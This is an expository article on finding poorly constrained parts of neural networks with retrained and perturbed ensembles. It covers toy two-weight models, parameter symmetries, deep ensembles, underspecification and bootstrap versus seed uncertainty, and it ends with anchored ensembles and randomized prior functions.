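# Finding the poorly constrained parts of neural networks with ensembles and perturbations

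## What does it mean for part of a network to be poorly constrained?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function reproduces a set of examples, the training data, reasonably well. A large network can usually fit the same training data with many different settings of its weights, and two networks with different settings may work differently inside or give different answers on inputs outside that data. A part of a network is poorly constrained when it can vary substantially without worsening the fit to the training data.

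One way to find poorly constrained parts of a network is to make copies of it and see what varies among them. A copy here is a network that fits the same training data about as well as the original. Training again from scratch with new random choices produces a retrained copy. Moving the trained network's weights a short distance produces a perturbed copy, as long as the network still fits the data about as well. An ensemble is a set of copies studied together, and the spread of a quantity is how much it varies across the ensemble. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because retrained and perturbed copies of the same network can have very different spreads.

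### How training sets the weights

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) describes a network as a function that maps an input x to an output y and depends on θ, the set of all its weights. The architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers, determines which functions the network can compute, and the weights determine which of these it does compute. In a simple layer, each unit, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A "component" is any identifiable part of a network, such as a neuron, a whole layer or an attention head, which is a part of many language models that carries information from one position in a text to another.

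The loss measures how badly the network fits the training data. It is the discrepancy between output and target, for instance the squared difference, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The final weights depend on the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Both are usually random, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run. Gawlikowski and colleagues therefore treat the trained weights as a random variable even when data and architecture stay the same, and they consider it very unlikely that two runs arrive at the same weights.

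Whether a difference in weights matters depends on what else changes with it. A model with two weights is enough to show the main possibilities.

### Two weights and one training point

Let the model be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training set contain one example, the input x = (1, 1) with target y = 2. The squared-error loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The loss is zero for every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the perfect solutions form a straight line.

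| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output at (1, 1) | Part of that output from w₁x₁ | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The data do not determine either weight, since w₁ can take any value as long as w₂ makes up the difference. They also do not determine what each component does. Suppose the model's two components are the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, and the first is ablated, meaning its output is set to zero. At the training input, this reduces the output to zero in the model with weights (2, 0) but does not change it in the model with weights (0, 2). Finally, the data do not determine the prediction at any new input where x₁ and x₂ differ. Every solution has the form w₁ = 1 + s and w₂ = 1 − s for some number s, so the output is x₁ + x₂ + s(x₁ − x₂). The last term is zero when x₁ = x₂ and equals 2s at (1, −1).

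A component's role can be undetermined even when every prediction that matters is fixed. Suppose the model will only ever receive inputs with x₁ = x₂. All the solutions then give identical predictions, but ablation still gives conflicting answers about which component those predictions depend on. This ambiguity matters to a researcher who wants to explain the computation, but not to a user who only needs predictions. If inputs such as (1, −1) do turn up later, the predictions themselves can differ between solutions. Held-out data, which developers set aside to test a trained model, will not reveal this problem if they also have x₁ = x₂, because every solution scores perfectly on them. This is called underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

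Gradient descent still ends at one point on the line. The loss has the same slope in w₁ and w₂, so each step changes both by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. That difference is the prediction at (1, −1), so the seed determines this prediction and the training example has no influence on it. A run that begins at (0.5, 0.1) ends at (1.2, 0.8) and predicts 0.4 at (1, −1), while a run that begins at (0.1, 0.5) predicts −0.4.

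Two matrices describe this kind of freedom in larger networks. The first is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A small step d in the weights away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, so H determines how steeply the loss rises in each direction. In the two-weight model, all four entries of H equal 2, so the curvature is 4 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). A direction along which the training loss barely changes, such as (1, −1), is called a flat direction.

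The Fisher information F instead describes how a step changes the network's outputs. Each output is treated as a probability distribution, for example a bell curve centred on the predicted value. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that a small step d moves this distribution by about ½dᵀFd, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, point out that F does not depend on the targets for squared error and the usual classification loss, so it can be computed for unlabelled inputs. In the two-weight model, changing the weights along (1, −1) has no effect on the output at the training input, so F is zero along that direction there. At the new input (1, −1), the same step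 changes the output, and F is positive along it. As in this example, some step changes an open prediction without raising the loss on the training data.

### Freedom near one solution, and differences between solutions

In the two-weight model, one can move from any solution to any other without raising the loss. Solutions can also be separated by regions of higher loss. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² for a single weight w has minima at w = 1 and w = −1. The second derivative, 12w² − 4, is 8 at both minima, so the loss rises steeply around each. If a copy may have a loss of at most 0.01, a perturbation that starts from w = 1 must keep w between about 0.95 and 1.05, and w looks tightly fixed. Retraining, however, can reach either minimum, because gradient descent with small steps ends at 1 from any positive starting value and at −1 from any negative one. If the starting values are symmetric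 around zero, half the copies end at each minimum, and w has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Both measurements are correct. Small perturbations measure the freedom near one solution, whereas retraining also picks up differences between solutions.

Whether the sign of w matters depends on how the network uses w. If the network outputs w² on every input, the minima at 1 and −1 give the same function. Suppose instead that the network computes (1 − x)w² + xw, and the only training example is x = 0 with target 1. The loss is again (w² − 1)², and every retrained copy is correct at x = 0. At x = 1, however, the network outputs w, so half the copies output 1 and half output −1. Small perturbations around either solution would not reveal this disagreement.

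Real networks show a similar gap. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from several random initializations, forming what is called a deep ensemble, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They also sampled new weights around each solution using four methods, including steps in random directions and Gaussian noise fitted to the last part of training. The sampled networks made predictions similar to those of the solution they came from. Networks from different initializations disagreed with one another much more, even though they reached similar accuracy. The gap widened on harder tasks and with more powerful networks, so it does not seem limited to small models, although the largest network tested was a ResNet50.

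The one-weight example exaggerates how isolated solutions are, though. Moving from −1 to 1 requires passing through w = 0, where the loss is 1, but with millions of weights there are paths around such barriers. Fort and colleagues describe earlier work in which the straight line between two independently trained networks crossed a region of high loss, but a curved path of low loss connected every pair tried. Some changes of seed also separate networks more than others. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), retraining with new initial weights and a new data order reliably ends in a different basin, or region of low loss. The same paper cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues that if two runs are identical up to some point early in training, and then differ only in data order and image augmentation, a straight line of low loss connects the resulting networks. Two runs that split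 late may therefore be much more alike than two that never shared any weights.

### When weights vary and the function does not

Changing w to −w in a network that outputs w² is a symmetry because it alters the weights but leaves the function unchanged on every input. Ordinary networks have an enormous number of symmetries. In the notation of *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), a layer of hidden units (units between input and output) contributes the sum of the terms aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the offset of unit j, σ is the non-linear function, and aⱼ holds the outgoing weights. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so swapping two units along with all their weights moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes. A layer of d units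 can be ordered in d! ways, which for 128 units is a 216-digit number.

Attention heads within a layer can trade places in the same way, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Their survey also covers units with the S-shaped function tanh, where flipping the sign of every incoming and outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. Because units can trade places, neuron 17 in one retrained copy may do the job of neuron 80 in another. Comparing neurons by position would then show a large spread in both, even if only the numbering had changed. Fort and colleagues found the weight vectors of separately trained networks almost perpendicular to each other. That alone would not show that the functions differed, so their conclusion depends on the disagreement in predictions.

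ReLU units add a continuous symmetry, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling produces a flat direction at every minimum, where the Hessian has zero curvature. Kühn and Rosenow note that trading places produces no zero curvature; it leads to a separate point, often far away. Rescaling can also change the curvature in the steep directions. For a single unit a·ReLU(wx) trained at x = 1 with target 1, the greatest curvature is 4 when a = w = 1 and about 200 when a = 10 and w = 0.1, although the function is the same. The steepness of the loss in some weight therefore doesn't directly measure how firmly the data determine what the network does.

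Flat directions need not be symmetries. Miani (2026), in the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, distinguishes two reasons why different weights can give the same outputs. Symmetries make the outputs agree on all inputs. A network with more weights than the data can determine also has weight settings that agree on the training inputs but need not agree on others. The line of solutions in the two-weight model is of this second kind. Its flat direction has zero curvature, as a symmetry's would, so we can only tell the two apart by comparing outputs on other inputs.

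Kühn and Rosenow trained a fully connected ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, then removed the non-linear functions between its layers to get a linear model whose flat directions they could count. Of the linear model's directions, 383,232 leave the function unchanged on every input. Another 26,748 change it only along input directions in which the training images hardly vary, and these are the counterpart of (1, −1) in the two-weight model. The data strongly constrain the remaining 900. In the ReLU network, most of these symmetries hold only approximately, but its steepest directions lined up well with the 900. On this count, about 93 per cent of the directions only give different descriptions of the same function, and the predictions that the data leave open depend on a much smaller set. The exact share depends on their choice to keep the 100 input directions that hold 90 per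 cent of the variance, and on their use of a plain network that classified only 53 per cent of test images correctly.

Removing every symmetry before comparing networks requires knowing all of them. Mathematicians have a complete list for some architectures, under stated conditions, but ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries, as Zhao and colleagues explain. For example, a unit whose weighted sum is never positive always outputs zero, so its weights can change a good deal with no effect.

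### Uncertainty about the model and randomness in the outcome

Disagreement among copies is often taken as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, is randomness in the outcome itself. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as what would remain "with perfect knowledge of the true distribution" of outcomes for a given input.

The two-weight model can show either kind of uncertainty without the other. Suppose outcomes at (1, 1) are 1 or 3 with equal probability. After many observations, training under squared error fixes w₁ + w₂ very near 2, so all copies agree on that prediction, but each outcome still differs from it by about 1. At (1, −1), the copies disagree even if the outcome involves no chance. One noiseless observation there would remove the disagreement, while a million more at (1, 1) would not. *JUCAL* states the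 usual expectation that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. The example shows that the new data must also constrain the direction that the existing data leave open.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not sharp. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as chance, but which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. A more practical confusion is between uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about predictions. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the trained weights, according to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025). Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that uncertainty about weights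 need not correspond to any reducible uncertainty about predictions, because many weights can map to one prediction. For example, retrained copies of the network that outputs w² split evenly between w = 1 and w = −1, but there is no uncertainty about any output.

When we call a weight, a head or a prediction poorly constrained, we need to state what varies, among which copies, and on which inputs. In the two-minimum example, the weight w is poorly constrained among retrained copies but well constrained among perturbed ones. In the two-weight model, the prediction can vary at the input (1, −1) but is fixed at (1, 1).

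## What does disagreement among retrained copies measure?

Copies of the two-weight model that start from different seeds disagree at the input (1, −1). *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using this kind of disagreement to estimate how uncertain a full-sized network's predictions are. The method needs few changes to ordinary training and has become a common way to estimate uncertainty.

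### The recipe for a deep ensemble

1. Choose a loss that a network can minimize, on average, only by outputting the true probabilities. The usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, has this property. If the target is a number, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the loss is minus the log-probability of the target under the bell curve they describe.
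2. Give M networks of the same architecture different random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. On a new input, run all M networks and average their predicted probabilities.

For a numerical target, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the M means. Its variance is the average of the M variances plus the variance of the M means. The average variance is the noise the networks predict in the outcome, and the variance of the means is the spread. In the two-weight example, the two runs that predicted 0.4 and −0.4 at (1, −1) have an average of 0 and a spread of 0.16.

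Every network trains on the same data, by design. An older way to make models differ is the bootstrap, which draws n examples at random, with replacement, from a dataset of n and trains a model on the result. The draw misses any given example with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 per cent for large n, so each network would train on only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their ensembles worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling gave enough variety.

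They tested the recipe on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A single network misclassified 22.2 per cent of test photographs, five networks together 19.1 per cent, and ten 18.7 per cent. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, which belong to none of the ten classes. The average prediction on letters became less confident as the ensemble grew, while predictions on digits stayed confident. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Copies can therefore agree on a wrong answer when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar one.

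### From predictions to a measure of spread

An average prediction doesn't show whether the networks agree. Suppose four copies classify a photograph as a cat or a dog. The average probability of "cat" is 0.5 if every copy gives it 0.5, but also if two copies give it 0.9 and two give it 0.1.

Entropy separates the two cases. For an outcome with probabilities pₖ, the entropy H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is. With two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class is certain, to 1, when both are equally likely.

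| Probabilities of "cat" | Average probability | Entropy of the average | Average of the copies' entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The difference in the last column is the usual measure of spread for classifiers. If pₘ is the prediction of copy m and p̄ is the average prediction, it is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

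This quantity, I, is the mutual information between the identity of a randomly picked copy and a label drawn from that copy's predicted probabilities. It is the average amount by which knowing which copy was picked reduces the uncertainty about the label. In the ensemble that agrees, knowing the copy makes no difference. Researchers usually interpret the average of the copies' entropies as aleatoric uncertainty and I as epistemic uncertainty.

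Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the KL divergences between each copy's prediction and the average prediction, which gives M times I. The divergence for copy m is Σₖ pₘₖ log pₘₖ − Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ. Averaged over the copies, Σₖ pₘₖ log pₘₖ is minus their average entropy and −Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ is H(p̄), so the average divergence is H(p̄) minus the average entropy, which is I.

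The variance of the copies' probabilities is simpler to compute. It is 0 for the ensemble that agrees and 0.16 for the one that splits. But the two measures can rank inputs differently, because I is more sensitive to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Two copies with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 have the same variance as two with 0.48 and 0.52, but their I is about nine times as large (0.0108 bits against 0.0012).

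### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Averaging helps users who can run several networks, but most developers deploy only one, and its behaviour may depend on an arbitrary seed. Researchers already knew that many solutions can fit the same data, but underspecification became a general concern when D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found its effects in systems for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

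They retrained each system several times, usually changing only the seed, and checked that the copies scored almost equally on held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe how a network reaches its answers. Some stress tests compared groups within the test set, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and still others changed one detail of an input and compared the outputs.

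Low accuracy on a stress test isn't enough to show underspecification. For example, doctors often draw in ink around lesions they think are cancerous, so a skin-lesion classifier can learn to rely on the ink. Because the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training data, every accurate copy would probably share this fault. D'Amour and colleagues instead examined how much the copies differed, whether held-out accuracy predicted the differences, and whether the differences were too systematic to be noise from a finite test set.

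For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains distorted versions of the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across 50 copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
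| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much across copies on pixelated photographs as on undistorted ones. A copy's accuracy on the undistorted photographs also poorly predicted its accuracy on the distorted ones. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was only about twice as large as on ImageNet, but training constrained the copies' individual answers much less than their overall accuracy. Two copies gave different labels to 51 per cent of ObjectNet photographs on average, compared with about 25 per cent of ImageNet photographs from the same categories. On the full ImageNet test set, they disagreed on 16 per cent.

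The text case used BERT, a language model that developers train first on a large body of text (pretraining) and then on a specific task (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, for 100 copies per task. One task was to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. All the copies were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by profession, and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected the answer. The correlation between this effect and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the copies. More accurate copies did not reliably show a weaker or stronger correlation.

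Copies from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other on this test. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one pretrained network many times will therefore miss the differences that pretraining can cause. This matters in practice because pretraining a large model several times is expensive.

The choice of starting values can also affect the spread. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook epidemic model, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. They cannot distinguish β = 0.3 with D = 10 from β = 0.7 with D = 2, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Yet about 30 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5 per cent at the peak of the second. When the researchers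 fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, and drawing that value from a different distribution changed the distribution of forecasts.

### New seeds or new data

A trained network depends on its seed and on the particular examples in its training set. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. Researchers have since studied how much uncertainty this leaves out.

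In the two-weight model, the two sources can affect different predictions. Suppose the training set has 100 observations at (1, 1), half with outcome 1 and half with outcome 3. A new seed still changes only the prediction at (1, −1). A new sample of 100 outcomes typically shifts the prediction at (1, 1) by about 0.1 and has no effect at (1, −1). A deep ensemble would therefore show no spread at (1, 1), although the data determine that prediction only to within about 0.1.

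Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both sources in real networks. Collecting many new datasets is rarely practical, so they used a form of the bootstrap that gives every training example a random positive weight, with the weights summing to one. Each network still trains on every example, whereas the older bootstrap leaves out 37 per cent of them. They reweighted the data B times and trained B networks with different seeds on each version.

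Let p_bs be the prediction from reweighted dataset b and seed s, let p̄_b be the average over seeds for dataset b, and let p̄ be the average over everything. The bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty is H(p̄) minus the average of H(p_bs). Subtracting and adding the average of H(p̄_b) splits it into two terms:

- resampling term = H(p̄) − average over b of H(p̄_b)
- seed term = average over b of [H(p̄_b) − average over s of H(p_bs)]

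The seed term is the deep-ensemble formula averaged over the reweighted datasets. The resampling term measures how much the seed-averaged prediction varies with the data.

Jain and Bates compared these terms on four classification tasks. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data for each task. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs.

| Task | Networks | Ensemble size B | Resampling term ÷ seed term | Deep-ensemble spread ÷ seed term |
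|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC, 900 images of skin lesions | Small network on top of a fixed pretrained one | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News, 120,000 news articles | TinyBERT, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

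On these figures, the seed accounts for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the bootstrap estimate, and an ordinary deep ensemble captures most of the seed's share. The seed's true share may be higher, because an average over a few seeds still contains some seed variation, which counts towards the resampling term. When the spread is small, this adds about 1/B to the ratio for B seeds, or 0.1 with ten seeds and 0.25 with four. That would be about half of the measured ratio on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the skin-lesion and news tasks, all the networks share one pretrained model, so the seed term leaves out any variation from pretraining.

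The balance could still differ for networks trained longer and to higher accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes through the data and averaged 83 per cent accuracy, well below what a ResNet-18 can reach.

In a smaller experiment, Jain and Bates took one trained digit classifier and, without retraining it, approximated how reweighting the data would move the weights in its last two layers. The resulting spread was about a tenth of an estimate from dropout, which randomly switches off units while the network makes predictions. They suggest that their estimate was low because a single trained network cannot show the variation between seeds.

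### A theorem that needs well-constrained weights

Jain and Bates also give a theoretical reason for using the bootstrap. Their theorem states that the bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty approaches the Bayesian estimate as the number of training examples n grows. The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution. Its estimate is the mutual information I, with the average taken over the posterior instead of over a handful of copies. Computing the posterior is impractical for a large network.

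The argument rests on a formula that both quantities approach for large n:

I ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ gₖᵀF⁻¹gₖ / pₖ.

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k at the new input, gₖ is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights, and F is the average Fisher information per training example. The term gₖᵀF⁻¹gₖ is large when the prediction is sensitive to changing the weights in a direction that has little effect on the training outputs. Under this formula, uncertainty should halve when the amount of data doubles.

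The inverse F⁻¹ exists only if every direction in weight space affects the network's outputs on training inputs. The theorem therefore assumes the parameters are identifiable, meaning that different weights give different predictions on the training distribution. It also assumes that some setting of the weights describes the data exactly. In the two-weight model, F is zero along (1, −1), so the formula would divide by zero for the prediction at the input (1, −1). The uncertainty there also would not shrink in proportion to 1/n as data at (1, 1) accumulate. The symmetries of ordinary networks also violate identifiability.

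Jain and Bates acknowledge that these assumptions can look doubtful for deep networks. Their measurements do not depend on the theorem, so the finding that seeds matter more than resampling in the four tasks still stands. But the doubts weaken support for the claim that the bootstrap total approximates the Bayesian answer, particularly for the poorly constrained predictions that an ensemble is supposed to find. The close match they show between the two is for a two-parameter logistic regression, where F⁻¹ exists.

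### What a deep ensemble leaves out

A more critical account comes from Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, who argue that all the common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. They separate procedural uncertainty, which comes from random choices in training, from data uncertainty, which comes from having one finite dataset among many possible ones. For numerical predictions, the two add up exactly:

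total variance = average over datasets of (variance across seeds) + variance across datasets of (average over seeds).

A deep ensemble estimates the variance across seeds for a single dataset. To see what this estimate misses, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on many separate datasets, with several seeds for each, and used the total variance as a reference.

In their real-data test, they predicted the logarithm of taxi trip times in New York. They divided about 1.2 million trips into 100 separate sets and trained five networks on each. Their figures imply a total variance of 0.0129, with 0.0096 procedural and 0.0033 from the data. A deep ensemble trained on a single set of the same size estimated 0.0083, which is most of the procedural part but 64 per cent of the total. The data part is about a third of the procedural part, within the range of 0.21 to 0.55 that Jain and Bates measured.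 The tasks and measures of spread differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. In both papers, though, seeds cause most of the variation, and deep ensembles mainly capture this part.

The gap was wider in an artificial task with 100 training examples, where the reference variance was 0.041 and the deep ensemble's estimate was 0.007. The omission of data uncertainty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Jiménez and colleagues report that procedural uncertainty was larger than data uncertainty at almost every input, so leaving out data uncertainty should reduce the estimate by less than half.

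They also doubt that the bootstrap can fill the gap. In the artificial task, an ensemble of bootstrapped networks estimated 0.006, slightly less than the deep ensemble, and in the taxi task the two estimates were almost equal. A bootstrap can only reuse the examples in the original dataset. Each bootstrapped network was trained on just 60 per cent of the data, unlike the reweighted networks of Jain and Bates, so the result does not directly refute the reweighting method. But Jain and Bates did not compare their bootstrap estimates for neural networks with networks trained on new datasets, a comparison that would settle the question.

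Changing the seed or resampling the data cannot reveal an error that every copy shares. The artificial task included a region where the true function oscillates quickly and the outcomes contain almost no noise. All the networks smoothed over the oscillation similarly, so the spread was small although the predictions were wrong. They also predicted too much noise there, because a network that outputs a mean and a variance raises the variance to cover its own error. If every copy predicts 1 where the outcome is always 3, the loss is lowest with a variance of (3 − 1)² = 4. The ensemble's estimates then show large aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, when the opposite is true.

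### More copies or more data?

The two papers draw different practical conclusions from similar measurements. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data, because seeds contribute the larger term. Averaging over more seeds makes the average prediction more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. In the two-weight model, if the starting weights are symmetric around zero, the average prediction at (1, −1) approaches 0 as the ensemble grows, whatever the true value is. Only an observation outside the line x₁ = x₂ would help to find that value. More data can also shrink the seed term. In the artificial task of Jiménez and colleagues, procedural uncertainty fell as the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples.

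Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical settings to treat an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and to check separately for shared errors. This is sensible advice for deep ensembles, which underestimated the reference variance on average in both tasks. But it does not hold for every method, because two approximations to the Bayesian posterior gave estimates more than 50 times the reference variance in the artificial task with 100 examples. Deep ensembles are not guaranteed to give a lower bound either, since drawing the initial weights of the two-weight model from a wider range would increase the spread at (1, −1) without any change in the data.

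Omitting data uncertainty matters less when the aim is to find which predictions a given training set leaves undetermined. Retraining with a new seed tests this directly because the data stay the same. Resampling changes the data, so the networks also disagree on predictions that this training set determines but another would have determined differently, such as the one at (1, 1).

New seeds reach only some of the solutions that fit the data, which is a more serious limitation for this purpose. D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol conservative for this reason. If every run of the two-weight model started with w₁ = w₂, every copy would predict 0 at (1, −1), even though the data allow any answer there.

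## When does disagreement among copies mislead?

An ensemble of retrained copies can mislead because the copies disagree by an amount that depends more on the training settings than on the data, or because they agree on a prediction that the data don't determine. Either can happen even when every copy fits the training data perfectly.

### How the initial weights set the size of the spread

In the two-weight model, gradient descent never changes w₁ − w₂, which is the prediction at (1, −1). If we draw each initial weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, this difference has variance α² + α² = 2α². The predictions at (1, −1) therefore have a standard deviation of 0.14 if α = 0.1 and 1.41 if α = 1, even though the training example is the same. Developers usually choose α to keep training stable, not to express a belief about the answer at (1, −1).

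Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let y hold the targets. The gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training cannot change the part of the initial weights w₀ that is perpendicular to all of them. The matrix P = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X picks out that part, and the final weights are

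w = Pw₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The last term is the same for every copy. All the disagreement comes from Pw₀, and the variance of the prediction at a new input x is α²‖Px‖², where ‖Px‖² is the squared length of the part of x that is perpendicular to the training inputs. For the two-weight model, this gives:

| Input x | ‖Px‖² | Standard deviation, α = 0.1 | Standard deviation, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
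| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.14 | 1.41 |

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution over the weights. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of τ and the data contain no noise, the posterior variance of the prediction is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this value, so it is a hundred times too small when α = 0.1 and τ = 1.

To check the formula, Young simulated a linear model with 60 weights and 20 training examples. Young ran the experiment ten times, using eleven values of α between about 0.03 and 10 and 256 copies for each value. The measured variance differed from α²‖Px‖² by a median of 1.9 per cent. With τ set to 1, the ensemble's variance ranged from about a thousandth to a hundred times the Bayesian value, and matched it only where α equalled τ.

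In linear models, ensemble disagreement identifies the predictions that the training data leave undetermined and ranks them in the same order as the Bayesian calculation, although the size of the disagreement is arbitrary. The ranking matches because the ensemble variance and the Bayesian variance both contain the factor ‖Px‖², which depends only on the inputs and is zero exactly when the training data determine the prediction. Young's conclusion that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty is therefore too broad for linear models.

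Even the ranking is reliable only if all the initial weights have the same scale. Suppose a model has two further weights, attached to inputs that are always zero in the training set, and their initial standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. The data contain no information about either weight, yet predictions that depend on the second will have ten times the spread of predictions that depend on the first. Ordinary networks can have this problem too, because their initial scales often differ between layers.

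Weight decay, a common training option, can remove the spread altogether. It adds a small penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which then has a single minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ). Every fully trained copy therefore predicts 0 at (1, −1), however small λ is. The copies agree because the penalty selects one of the many solutions, even though the training example still doesn't constrain that prediction.

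### Making the spread relative to a stated prior

A modified penalty can give the spread a definite meaning. Instead of pulling every copy towards zero, it pulls each copy towards its own random draw from a prior. This is called anchoring. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it produces exact posterior samples for a linear model with bell-curve noise of variance σ² and a bell-curve prior of variance τ². For each copy, the procedure is:

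1. Draw a set of weights a from the prior.
2. Add fresh random noise of variance σ² to every training target.
3. Find the weights w that minimize the squared error on the noisy targets plus (σ²/τ²)‖w − a‖².

In the two-weight model, the data term does not depend on w₁ − w₂, so the penalty sets this difference to a₁ − a₂. The prediction at (1, −1) then has variance 2τ², as it should when the data provide no information about it. At (1, 1), the prediction is a compromise between the noisy target and the prior draw. With τ = 1 and σ = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 0.1, which matches the exact posterior. The penalized loss has one minimum for each draw, so the initial weights no longer affect the result once training finishes. The penalty replaces the arbitrary α with τ, whose value someone must choose and can defend or dispute.

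For neural networks, Osband and colleagues preferred a version that works with functions instead of weights. They give each copy a second network with fixed random weights, add its output to the trainable network's, and train the sum on noisy or resampled data. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one, and the copies agree. Elsewhere, the fixed networks help keep the copies' predictions different. Resampling alone may not be enough to make them differ. If every observed outcome is zero, every resampled dataset also contains only zeros, and all the copies may predict zero everywhere.

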